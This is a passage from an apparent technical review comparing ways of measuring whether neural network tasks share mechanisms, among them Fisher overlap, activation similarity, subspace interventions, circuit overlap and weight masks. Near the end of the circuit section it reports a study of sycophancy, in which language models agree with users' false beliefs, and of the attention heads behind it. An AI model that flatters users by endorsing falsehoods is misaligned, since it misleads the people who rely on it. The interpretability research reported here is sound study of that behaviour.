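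Sweeney compared CKA with the exact Fisher alignment of the output layer in ViT-B/16, using five fine-tuned networks for each of four image datasets. Across the 40 pairs that shared a dataset, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.43. The 95 percent interval would be about 0.14 to 0.65 if the pairs were independent, but they aren't, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Multiplying CKA by the error factor S_e raised the correlation to 0.79, so much of what CKA missed was in the errors. For ten pairs from different datasets, CKA averaged 0.57, although the alignment was zero by construction because the datasets shared no classes.

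When the texts differ, as in Sweeney's 100 text domains, activation similarity identifies the best source about as often as Fisher alignment does (46.3 and 45.7 percent of the time, respectively). This is probably because related texts tend to require related predictions, so the activations contain much of the same information as the errors.

Task2Vec shows a similar contrast in the layers before the classifier. Average activations couldn't separate the clothing tasks that used the same pictures, because they depend only on the pictures. Fisher information could, and the formula that Achille and colleagues derived for a two-layer network explains why. The Fisher entry for a weight leading into a feature contains the square of the classifier's weight on that feature. If the classifier for denim gives sleeve length a weight of zero, the weights that detect sleeves have Fisher entries of zero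 on that task, however much sleeves vary between the pictures.

Activation similarity measures whether the network represents two tasks' inputs similarly, while Fisher overlap measures whether its outputs on those tasks are sensitive to the same weights. One can therefore be high and the other low for the same pair of tasks without either measurement being wrong.

Activation scores, like Fisher scores, depend on coordinates. In the earlier network with three ReLU units, S_a is 0.50. Rescaling the shared unit by 10 makes its activations ten times as large and raises S_a to 1.00 without changing any output. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, found a related effect across ten language models. For each model, he ranked pairs of texts by how far apart they were. The average correlation between models' rankings was 0.88 when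 he used the predicted next words, but only 0.62 when he used activations from the middle layers. Random changes to the hidden coordinates that preserved the outputs lowered the activation-based correlation further but did not change the correlation based on predicted words. Some apparent differences between representations may therefore come from the choice of coordinates.

### Information that is present but unused

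Even identical activations don't establish a shared mechanism, because later layers can use them differently. The earlier addition and multiplication tasks had the same hidden activations, but the network then added them on one task and multiplied them on the other. Activations can also contain information that the network doesn't use. For example, a researcher might be able to read a sentence's length from a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, even though that neuron has no effect on the output.

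In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on eight small tasks, such as capitalizing a word or giving its opposite, with five worked examples in each prompt. A simple classifier could identify the task with 100 percent accuracy from the activation at the last token of the last example. But when Cheng and Zhang replaced this activation with the average from another task, the model never switched to the other task, at any of the 28 layers. When they set it to zero in layer 14, the model still answered every question correctly.

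Changing the activations at one position made no difference, apparently because the same information was available at many positions. But replacing them at every token of the worked examples in layer 8 led the model to capitalize the word in 48 of 50 prompts that asked it to repeat the word.

Even this broader replacement worked for few pairs of tasks, with an average success rate of 16.7 percent over all 56 ordered pairs. It failed completely between capitalizing a word and capitalizing it with a full stop at the end, although the operation is the same. Success correlated only weakly (0.31) with the similarity of the tasks' activations. Most of these tests used only ten prompts per pair, so the rates for individual pairs are rough, but the results give little reason to treat activation similarity as a substitute for an intervention.

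### Testing a subspace on another task

A stronger test looks for directions that control the answer on one task and then checks whether they also control it on another. A common method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, describe as looking for a subspace that causally carries a concept. Let R be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one. DAS takes the activation h from one input and h′ from another, and replaces h with

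h + RRᵀ(h′ − h)

The method swaps the part of the activation that lies in the chosen subspace and leaves the rest alone. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains R until the swap changes the answer as intended. To compare tasks, one applies the trained R to the other task without further training.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested how language models track what is true in different contexts. In a typical prompt, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, and the text then mentions the cup again. Other prompts replace the painting with somebody's belief, the past or a hypothetical situation. The researchers trained an eight-dimensional subspace to make the model switch to the colour from one type of context, then applied it to the other types.

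| Model | Switches on the trained context type | Switches on other types | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 92% | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 |

Random eight-dimensional subspaces also caused a switch 28 to 38 percent of the time, so the raw percentages overstate the trained subspace's effect. The transfer index corrects for this. It is 0 if the trained subspace does no better than a random one, and 1 if it works as well on other types of context as on its own. Steele and colleagues decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism. All three averages meet this threshold, but Qwen and Falcon each had a run below it (0.67 and 0.66).

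This is much better evidence of sharing than similar activations are, because the same directions change the answer in several contexts. It still doesn't show that every step is the same. The attention heads that write the colours to the output overlapped only partly between types of context, and the overlap varied between models.

The same paper also reports a case where two uses of one fact depend on different directions. The prompt gives a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subspace trained to change the colour the model reports did so every time but never changed who received the object. A subspace trained on the recipient changed the recipient every time and the reported colour only 32 percent of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the colour subspace also changed the recipient in 49 percent of cases.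 Knowing that both answers depend on the colour of the same object is therefore not enough to conclude that a single subspace controls them.

Trinley and colleagues used frozen subspaces to compare three ways of choosing a pronoun within a single task. For a sentence about a technician, a model could reuse the pronoun the text gave the technician, follow a stereotype about the occupation, or repeat the most recent pronoun. They trained a subspace for each strategy and tested all three on three sets of sentences. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reuse and stereotype subspaces reached 94 and 81 percent on one set but only 32 to 39 percent on the others. The recency subspace reached only 53 percent on the first set but 90 and 78 percent on the others.

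The conclusion that reuse and stereotype behave as one overlapping subspace is less convincing than the conclusion that recency is separate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reuse subspace came from layer 14 and the stereotype subspace from layer 7, so their similar scores don't show that they occupy the same directions in any one layer.

A failed transfer is also hard to interpret, because a model could run the same algorithm on two tasks using different activation directions. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) compared subspaces for interactions between prompt elements in two domains. Without a mapping between the subspaces, one type of interaction transferred inconsistently. Learning a mapping from one subspace to the other improved transfer between the domains, including on held-out data.

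But the mapping makes the test easier to pass. Steele and colleagues point to a 2025 result that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. A simple linear map that works on new data is still evidence of similar structure in two places, but showing that the tasks share one copy requires the test to succeed without a mapping.

The size of the overlap between two causal subspaces can also be misleading. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) studied how models refuse different categories of requests. The strength and sign of the effect that an intervention for one category had on another depended on both the overlap between their subspaces and how well each category's directions aligned with those that determine whether the model refuses.

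### Directions that many tasks use

In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for activation directions that all of their tasks use, rather than comparing tasks in pairs. They recorded activations while language models generated answers to questions about arithmetic, common sense, science and other subjects. They then subtracted each task's average, pooled the activations and found the main directions of variation. They counted a direction as shared if it accounted for at least 0.1 percent of the variation on every task. In one layer of Llama-2-7B, the shared directions formed a 32-dimensional subspace.

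Some directions might pass this test by chance, so the count was repeated on data with the activations permuted within each task and on data with the activations scrambled by orthogonal transformations. Both controls produced almost no shared directions, and neither ever reached the count from the real data.

Shao and colleagues then removed the shared directions while the model was generating its answer. This lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points on seven multiple-choice tasks, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 48.9 to 13.7 percent. The only task on which accuracy didn't fall was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the model had already been guessing. Accuracy also stayed near its original level in other controls, which reduced the activations' overall size by as much as removing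 the shared directions did. The effect remained when they tested on a task they had left out while finding the directions.

The tests provide good evidence that the tasks depend on common directions, but those directions may have little to do with how the model solves any particular task. Shao and colleagues took algebra questions on which removing the directions had changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and put the missing component back. A component from a different question, even one from another task, restored the answer about as often as the original, so the component must be largely interchangeable between questions. The directions were also associated with digits, line breaks and words that introduce an answer, which suggests that they help organize the response.

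Permuted activations, like a shuffled Fisher matrix, are a lenient baseline because almost any two language tasks share some structure. Picozzi used a stricter baseline to compare models. He removed the models' common geometry and compared the main directions of what remained with a null matched for size, which left only about 9 percent of the raw overlap between model families. For two tasks in one model, the equivalent would be to test whether a subspace that controls the first task also controls the second but has little effect on unrelated tasks with the same format.

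## Circuit-level evidence of sharing

Claims about mechanisms usually rest on circuits, so one way to test whether two tasks with high Fisher overlap share a mechanism is to compare their circuits. Researchers have compared circuits for many pairs of tasks, but the result depends heavily on which parts they count and how they select them. The convincing cases of sharing all rely on experiments beyond this comparison.

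### Finding a circuit with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for every part it tests. Most recent comparisons use a faster approximation, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced. It works on pairs of inputs. For example, the clean input "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is". Performance could then be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The method has four steps:

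1. Run the network on both inputs and record each component's activation, a on the clean input and a′ on the corrupted one.
2. Move the word embeddings in equal steps from the corrupted input to the clean one. At each step, compute the gradient of performance with respect to each activation, then average these gradients. Five steps are usual.
3. Multiply the average gradient by a′ − a. This estimates how much performance would change if one patched the corrupted activation into the clean run.
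4. Keep the components with the largest scores, ignoring the sign.

The same method can score connections between components, which researchers call edges. In a transformer, every component adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input, so there is an edge from each component to every later one. An edge's score is the change in the earlier component's activation times the average gradient at the later component's input.

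A small example shows why step 2 matters. Suppose performance is min(1, a), and a is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching would lower performance from 1 to 0. But the gradient at the clean input is 0, so a score based on that gradient alone would be 0. If the activation changes linearly with the input, its values at the five steps are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the last two, so the average is 0.6. The score is then −2 × 0.6 = −1.2, reasonably close to the true change of −1.

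Fisher entries on the clean input are zero here, as in the earlier example of min(1, a + b). EAP-IG also uses gradients, but with respect to activations instead of weights, and it estimates the effect of a large change. Because it compares paired inputs, anything the inputs share drops out. Multiplying an activation by α divides its gradient by α, so the scores don't depend on the scale of a hidden unit, and circuits avoid one of the worst problems of Fisher overlap.

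To test a circuit, researchers run the network on the clean input but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted run. They then compute

faithfulness = (performance with the circuit − corrupted performance) / (clean performance − corrupted performance)

If performance is 4 on the clean input, −4 on the corrupted input and 2.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (2.8 − (−4))/(4 − (−4)) = 6.8/8, or 0.85. Cross-task faithfulness is the same measure computed on inputs from task A with only the edges of task B's circuit intact.

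### Unrelated tasks with the same components

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. They used five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 2 and 4 billion weights, and six tasks:

- two-digit addition
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences like "Anna and Robert went to the shop, and Robert gave a ring to"
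- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a short passage
- easy multiple-choice science questions
- hard multiple-choice science questions

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10 percent of components by EAP-IG score. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the examples. They repeated this with individual MLP neurons. Then they set each circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

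| | Component circuits | Neuron circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by deleting a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component circuits were stable across examples but not specific to their tasks. For instance, deleting the science-question circuit hurt addition about as much as deleting the addition circuit did. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across examples.

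The lack of specificity comes with a large overlap between circuits. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, also called structural overlap, which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two random sets that each contain a tenth of the components would have an index of about 0.05. The component circuits for pairs of different tasks averaged 0.56, while the neuron circuits had almost no overlap except between the easy and hard science questions.

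Part of the 0.56 follows from counting components. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10 percent of the components contains about 24. For addition problems, an average of 23.7 of these are MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the same 26 blocks share at least 22 of them, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are. The similar damage from deleting either circuit is also unsurprising, because a model that has lost most of its MLP blocks would probably do badly at almost any task.

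In the Llama and Qwen models, attention heads make up more of the circuits, but MLP blocks are still heavily overrepresented. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks' circuits are MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attends to the beginning-of-text marker.

Li and Subramani also deleted only the components in one task's circuit that were missing from another's. Deleting addition's exclusive components removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, deleting the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself. This is some evidence that addition has a specialized part, but the rest of the component circuits seems to be general-purpose.

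Stable parts of a circuit can also be uninformative at a finer scale. For Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that express an activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Deleting the 256 features shared by at least half of the IOI examples left accuracy at 100 percent, but deleting each example's own most important features reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. They concluded that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

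The circuit found for a task also depends on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani repeated every circuit search with relevance patching, which replaces the ordinary gradient with one computed under modified rules. The contrast between components and neurons remained, with specificity gaps of 5.4 points for components and 26.8 for neurons. But for the same task and model, the component circuits from the two methods had a Jaccard index of only 0.23. By this measure, changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. An overlap between two circuits is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless the same method found both, and even then it may partly reflect what that method tends to select.

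### Why other studies find separate circuits

Two studies that compared edges found much less sharing. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* tested ten tasks in five models and kept the top 2.5 percent of edges. It includes the case of a model that adds numbers in figures and in words. The table gives the cross-task faithfulness in Qwen3-8B for some of the tasks:

| Circuit found on | Arithmetic in figures | Arithmetic in words | Spelling out an expression | Subject–verb agreement |
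|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in figures | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuit found on arithmetic written in words works as well on arithmetic written in numerals as the circuit found on numerals does. This is good evidence that the model uses much of the same machinery for both formats. Neither arithmetic circuit works for choosing between "is" and "are", and results were similar on the other grammar tasks.

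However, the separation is lopsided. The circuits for language tasks recovered 0.20 to 0.29 of the model's performance on arithmetic in figures, up to about half of what the arithmetic circuit recovered. The spelling circuit recovered 0.48, although turning "2 * 1 + 3" into words requires no calculation. Some of this transfer comes from the fixed circuit size, which can add edges that a simple task doesn't need but another task can use. When the researchers instead used the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuits transferred less.

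They also designed a pair of tasks to share an abstract operation. One asks which part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first, and the other asks for the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence. In Qwen3-8B, the expression circuit had a faithfulness of 0.57 on its own task but 0.14 on the other, and the sentence circuit had 0.69 and 0.18, so tasks that appear to share an operation need not use the same circuit.

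*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* compared five grammar and vocabulary tasks with five others, such as recalling capitals and tracking which object is in which box. The median Jaccard index between edge circuits was 0.11. The circuits contained 0.7 to 3 percent of a model's edges on average. Two random sets of 2 percent of the edges would have an index of about 0.01, so the overlap is low but well above chance. The circuits for grammar and vocabulary overlapped only slightly more with one another (0.15) than with the other circuits.

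Cross-task faithfulness separated the two groups better than the count of common edges did. Its median was 0.11 between different grammar and vocabulary tasks and 0.14 between the other tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 across the groups. All these values are low, so even within a group, one task's circuit can't simply replace another's. But the difference suggests that a few important edges matter more for transfer than a count of common edges would indicate.

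Two circuits can share components without sharing edges, which is one reason for the gap between 0.11 and Li and Subramani's 0.56. In the earlier network with two layers of switched weights, task A used the routes a–c and b–d, and task B used a–d and b–c. If we treat each weight as a component, the two circuits have the same components but no edges in common. Something similar happens in real models. In the grammar study, every circuit included every MLP block, but the circuits connected the blocks differently.

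Circuit size also affects the Jaccard index, because the MLP blocks make up a larger share of a small circuit. In a model with 672 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks, two circuits that contain all the blocks but share no heads have an index of 28/112, or 0.25, if each has 70 components. If each has 175, the index falls to 28/322, or 0.09.

These two reasons probably don't fully explain the difference. The grammar study also compared circuits of whole components, each containing about 25 percent of the model, and most of those overlaps were low too, whereas Li and Subramani found substantial overlap in circuits with 30 percent of the components. Excluding the common MLP backbone lowered the median overlap for edges only from 0.11 to 0.10, so the rest of the circuits overlapped almost as much.

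Another likely reason is the measure of performance. Li and Subramani used the log-probability of the correct answer, while the two edge studies mostly used the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer. A component that raises the logits of "is" and "are" equally doesn't change the difference between them, but it makes both more likely relative to all other words. A circuit based on log-probability can therefore include parts that only establish what kind of answer fits the prompt. Half of Li and Subramani's tasks were also multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, which would add to the overlap. No one seems to have varied these choices one at a time on the same tasks, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

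### Variants of a single task

If circuit overlap measures shared mechanism well, it should at least show when a circuit for one version of a task works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* with 136 pairs of variants in three models. They varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks but kept the same underlying rule. For example, an IOI sentence might mention three people instead of two, or use letters instead of names.

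An edge circuit was found for each variant and tested on the other variant in the pair. A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

| Outcome | Number of pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

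Most individual transfers succeeded (172 of 272), but both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the pairs. The Jaccard index would have been almost no help in predicting which pairs, because its median was nearly the same whether one or both circuits transferred, and only slightly lower when neither did.

The overlap was more informative within one ordered series. In a task with several boxes, each containing an object, Qwen2.5-7B had to name the object in a particular box. The circuit for the first box in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that box but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The Jaccard index was between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth. Box tasks account for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the overall figures mostly describe these tasks.

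Two tasks may share mechanisms even if a circuit transfers in only one direction, since one task's circuit may contain the other's. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit for adding two numbers didn't work on sums of three. This would make sense if adding three numbers required everything that adding two does, plus something more.

A single circuit's high faithfulness on two tasks doesn't prove that the tasks share a mechanism either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems and box questions in equal parts and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on box questions. But the circuit found on addition alone scored only −0.17 on box questions, and the one found on box questions alone scored only 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was largely a union of these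 two circuits. Of its edges, 28 percent were in both single-task circuits, 15 percent were only in the addition circuit, 55 percent were only in the box circuit, and 2 percent were in neither.

Cross-task faithfulness is informative only if researchers find the circuit on one task and test it on another. Even then, examples of what they call a single task may also use different mechanisms, in which case the circuit for that task would already be a mixture of them.

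### Three cases of reuse

Some claims of sharing are much better supported, because the researchers went on to test what the common parts do.

In the best-known case, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI in GPT-2 Medium with a task that lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. They traced each circuit with path patching, working backwards from the output and replacing the signal that one head sends to another. Of the 32 attention heads in either circuit, 25 (78 percent) were in both. They patched only paths between attention heads, so MLP blocks common to both circuits can't have inflated this figure.

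Merullo and colleagues also found that the heads had matching roles. In both tasks, early heads detect that a word has occurred before, and late "mover" heads copy a word from the text to the output. The tasks differ in the step between these two. In IOI, inhibition heads stop the mover heads from attending to the repeated name, so they copy the other one. In the colour task, a different group of heads directs the mover heads to the object in the question. When the researchers blocked this group's attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, about chance for three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9 percent.

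GPT-2 Medium originally answered only 49.6 percent of the colour questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. If the two tasks share a mechanism, making these heads behave as they do in IOI should improve accuracy. Merullo and colleagues tested this by adjusting four heads in the middle layers, and accuracy rose to 93.7 percent. The later heads also responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This is much stronger evidence than the 78 percent overlap, because it shows that knowledge of one circuit is useful for controlling the other.

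The grammar study later included both of these tasks, along with the box task, in newer models. The average Jaccard index between their edge circuits was 0.27, which was among the highest values in the study but far below 78 percent. The two figures don't conflict, because the models and methods were different, but they show how much apparent sharing depends on the unit of comparison.

The second case is a set of heads that count down to the end of a text. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write, for instance, a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". When they patched in activations from a prompt for a shorter sentence, the model was ready to end its sentence earlier. The patch had this effect at the "-word" token from about layer 4 to layer 18. Three heads in layer 18 read the length from this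 token, and their combined output grew as the end approached.

Dunefsky and colleagues then tested a task in which no length is stated. The prompt contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, and the model had to predict where a third would end. They replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from a prompt with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. The three heads also received similar signals in both tasks. Activations for a given sentence length most resembled those for a proportional string length, with an r² between 0.93 and 0.97.

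To look for other uses, they searched 10,000 samples of ordinary text for places where layer 18's attention output resembled its output near the end of a sentence, and found them near the ends of tweets, cryptographic codes and table cells. The evidence for these wider uses is weaker, because they chose the most interesting examples by hand and don't report how removing the three heads affects these tasks. The patching on sentences and strings shows that stored lengths control both tasks, but it changed all the activations at a token rather than the heads themselves.

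*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief, with judging whether a statement is true. The two tasks use different facts. For each task, the paper ranks the attention heads in twelve models by how much their output differs between true and false cases. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads are the same for both tasks, and the median overlap across the twelve models is 67 percent.

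In Gemma-2-2B, about one head would overlap by chance, but Pandey also used a stricter baseline, replacing one task with another. The overlap stayed at 13 heads when the replacement also involved judging correctness, and fell to 5 when it didn't. The 13 shared heads are therefore well above the overlap produced by even a loosely related task, which is itself above chance.

Path patching then showed that the connections between heads had nearly the same effects on both tasks, with a correlation of 0.993 over 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B. Pandey found similarly high correlations in Phi-4, a larger model from another company. Setting the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised its rate of sycophancy from 28 to 81 percent but hardly changed its accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69 to 70 percent, so the heads are not necessary for everything the model does.

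That last result also limits the claim of sharing. If the model can judge statements equally well without these heads, deleting them shows that they matter for resisting the user, but not that they are necessary for judging facts. Pandey draws the same distinction. The evidence that the heads causally contribute to both tasks comes mainly from path patching.

In the same paper, Pandey added a task in which the model agrees or disagrees with contested opinions that have no factual answer. In five models, the most important heads for this task overlapped with those for the other two tasks far more than chance would predict. But the outputs pointed in a nearly perpendicular direction, with a cosine below 0.14, compared with 0.43 to 0.81 between sycophancy and factual judgement. Setting the heads to zero had small and inconsistent effects on opinions. The tasks depend on heads in the same positions,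 but the heads carry different information, which is how premise P3 can fail.

### Consequences for Fisher scores

The effect of granularity applies to Fisher overlap as well. Suppose an attention head has two weights, with sensitivities of 1 and 0 on task A and 0 and 1 on task B. Compared weight by weight, the EWC overlap is 0. If we first add up the sensitivities within the head, it is 1. More generally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

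√(Σaᵢ · Σbᵢ) ≥ Σ√(aᵢbᵢ)

for the weights in any group, so adding up entries within heads or layers can never lower the EWC overlap. A high score for whole components may therefore show only that both tasks use them, so researchers need to score the control tasks at the same granularity.

Fisher scores also can't represent sharing in one direction. All three scores are symmetric, but 86 of Rai and colleagues' 136 pairs transferred only one way. A score is below 1 both when one task uses all of the other's machinery and more, and when each task has some machinery of its own.

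A similar ambiguity arises when a task's examples use different mechanisms, because Fisher matrices, like most circuits, are averages over examples. An EWC overlap of 0.5 could mean either that every example of task A depends partly on the weights that task B uses, or that half of the examples in each task use a common mechanism and the other half use separate ones. Computing the matrices for subsets of examples would help distinguish these cases.

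None of these circuit studies compares its results with Fisher overlap on the same tasks, and the Fisher studies discussed earlier don't trace circuits, so they leave open how often high Fisher overlap goes together with a shared circuit in a trained language model. The ten arithmetic and language tasks would be a good place to start, because they form 45 pairs in each model and their cross-task faithfulness is already known in both directions. One could compute the Fisher overlap for every pair and check whether it ranks the pairs similarly to cross-task faithfulness. The spelling tasks would be especially useful, since they use the same expressions as the arithmetic tasks but require no calculation. If arithmetic in figures had a higher Fisher overlap with spelling out those figures than with arithmetic in words, the overlap would probably reflect the input more than the computation.

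## Weight masks and parameter decomposition

Circuit studies mostly compare activations and components, so they reveal little about individual weights. Learned masks and parameter decomposition work on weights, as Fisher scores do, but test what the weights do by deleting some of them. Learned masks delete individual weights, while parameter decomposition splits the weights into new parts and deletes some of those.

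### Learned masks

A weight mask assigns each weight in a network a 1, which keeps the weight, or a 0, which sets it to zero. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) train masks to find the weights responsible for a particular task. They first train the network as usual and freeze it. They then give each weight a number l, and the mask keeps the weight with probability 1/(1 + e^(−l)). This probability starts at 0.9. They draw random masks from these probabilities, measure the loss on one task, and adjust the values of l by gradient descent. Since a jump from 0 to 1 has no useful derivative, they use the gradient of a smooth approximation. A penalty pushes all the probabilities down, so a weight should survive only if the task needs it. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5.

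The mask's entries have to be 0 or 1 because rescaling weights might build a new function instead of finding an existing one. To compare two tasks, researchers run the network on both, first with only the weights the mask keeps and then with only the weights it removes. If the tasks depend on separate weights, removing the weights for task A should ruin performance on task A and leave task B intact.

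Weight masks avoid two problems with Fisher scores. When the one-weight model is very confident, its Fisher information is tiny, but a mask would still keep the weight because the model performs at chance without it. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the sizes of its weights and therefore their Fisher scores, but a weight set to zero stays zero, so the same mask gives the same outputs.

Redundancy is harder for masks to handle. In the earlier network with output min(1, a + b), either part is enough on its own, so the penalty will remove one of them, and the choice may be random. Two tasks that both use both parts could therefore end up with masks that have nothing in common. Running a task on only the weights its mask removed would reveal the redundancy, because the task would still work.

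### Addition, multiplication and two additions

Csordás and colleagues designed two experiments, one with two different operations and one with the same operation performed twice. In the first, a network receives two two-digit numbers and a flag that tells it to add or multiply them, and it outputs the last two digits of the result. Both operations use the same input and output units. In the second, the network computes two separate sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own input and output units. The researchers trained feedforward networks and LSTMs, which are networks that process input in steps and carry a memory between them.

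Addition and multiplication shared weights mainly in the first and last layers, and less in between. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the Jaccard index could be at most 1/3.8, or 0.26, even if multiplication used all of addition's weights. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divided the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set, which gives 1 when one task's weights include all of the other's.

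The two sums shared few weights, although the operation and the range of numbers were identical. Here is what happened when the researchers removed the weights that each mask had kept:

| Network | Removed weights | Accuracy on that task | Accuracy on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
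| LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Feedforward | First sum | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Second sum | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM | First sum | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Second sum | 2% | 99% |

An LSTM that received the two pairs of numbers one after the other gave almost the same result as the one that received them together. Weight sharing depended more on the location of the inputs and outputs than on the operation. Different operations can therefore use the same weights, and a network can learn the same operation twice in separate weights, so weight sharing does not establish whether two tasks share a mechanism.

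Csordás and colleagues tested whether the masks could detect sharing by copying the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so that the hidden layers received identical signals for both. The two masks then agreed almost perfectly in the hidden layers. A single adder could evidently have served both sums, but training didn't produce one. They suggest that routing is difficult for ordinary networks. To reuse an adder, a network has to convert both pairs of numbers to the same format, using the same kind of weights that also do the calculating.

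However, removing only the hidden weights in one sum's mask, while keeping all the input and output weights, left accuracy at around 90 percent on both sums. The hidden layers apparently contain several subnetworks that can add, and a mask contains one sufficient set of weights rather than all the weights the network uses. So the experiment is good evidence that separate copies exist, but weaker evidence that each sum normally relies on only one of them.

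They also returned to the rearranged digits on which Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found high overlap near the output. They trained a network on one rearrangement after another and froze the weights each task used. They also gave each task a new first layer, which could have undone the rearrangement and let the tasks reuse the rest of the network. But the tasks shared less than 20 percent of their weights until a layer had no unused weights left, when sharing rose. Sharing also rose in the later layers when the researchers initialized the masks to favor weights from earlier tasks. The same two tasks can thus share more or fewer weights depending on the spare capacity and the training method.

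All of these networks were small and learned only a few tasks. Large pretrained models may behave differently, and the arithmetic circuits in Qwen3-8B did transfer between figures and words.

### Overlapping subnetworks in BERT

In a pretrained model, the overlap found between tasks is often hard to explain. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) trained separate copies of BERT on the nine GLUE tasks. They then removed attention heads and MLP blocks from each copy for as long as it kept at least 90 percent of its performance. They chose what to remove by placing a hypothetical switch on each component and averaging the absolute gradient of the loss with respect to that switch. This measure is closely related to a Fisher score for whole components.

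The surviving subnetworks overlapped more than they would have if chosen independently. Those for MRPC (recognizing paraphrases) and QNLI (judging whether a text answers a question) shared over half their heads. But the overlap didn't follow the type of task. MRPC's subnetwork overlapped less with that of QQP, which is also about paraphrases, than with that of MNLI, which is about whether one sentence follows from another.

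Shared linguistic knowledge didn't explain the overlap either. Prasanna and colleagues sorted the heads by their attention patterns and set aside simple ones, such as always attending to the previous word or to punctuation, leaving only patterns that could plausibly encode a linguistic relation. Heads that survived in every run were no more likely than other heads to have such a pattern (correlation 0.015). They leave open whether combinations of heads encode something that single heads don't.

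The subnetworks were also unstable. Repeating the procedure on the same task with five random initializations of the final classifier left different sets of heads. Agreement between the runs was only 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so many choices would have worked about equally well. Overlap between two tasks' subnetworks is hard to interpret when the subnetwork for a single task varies this much between runs.

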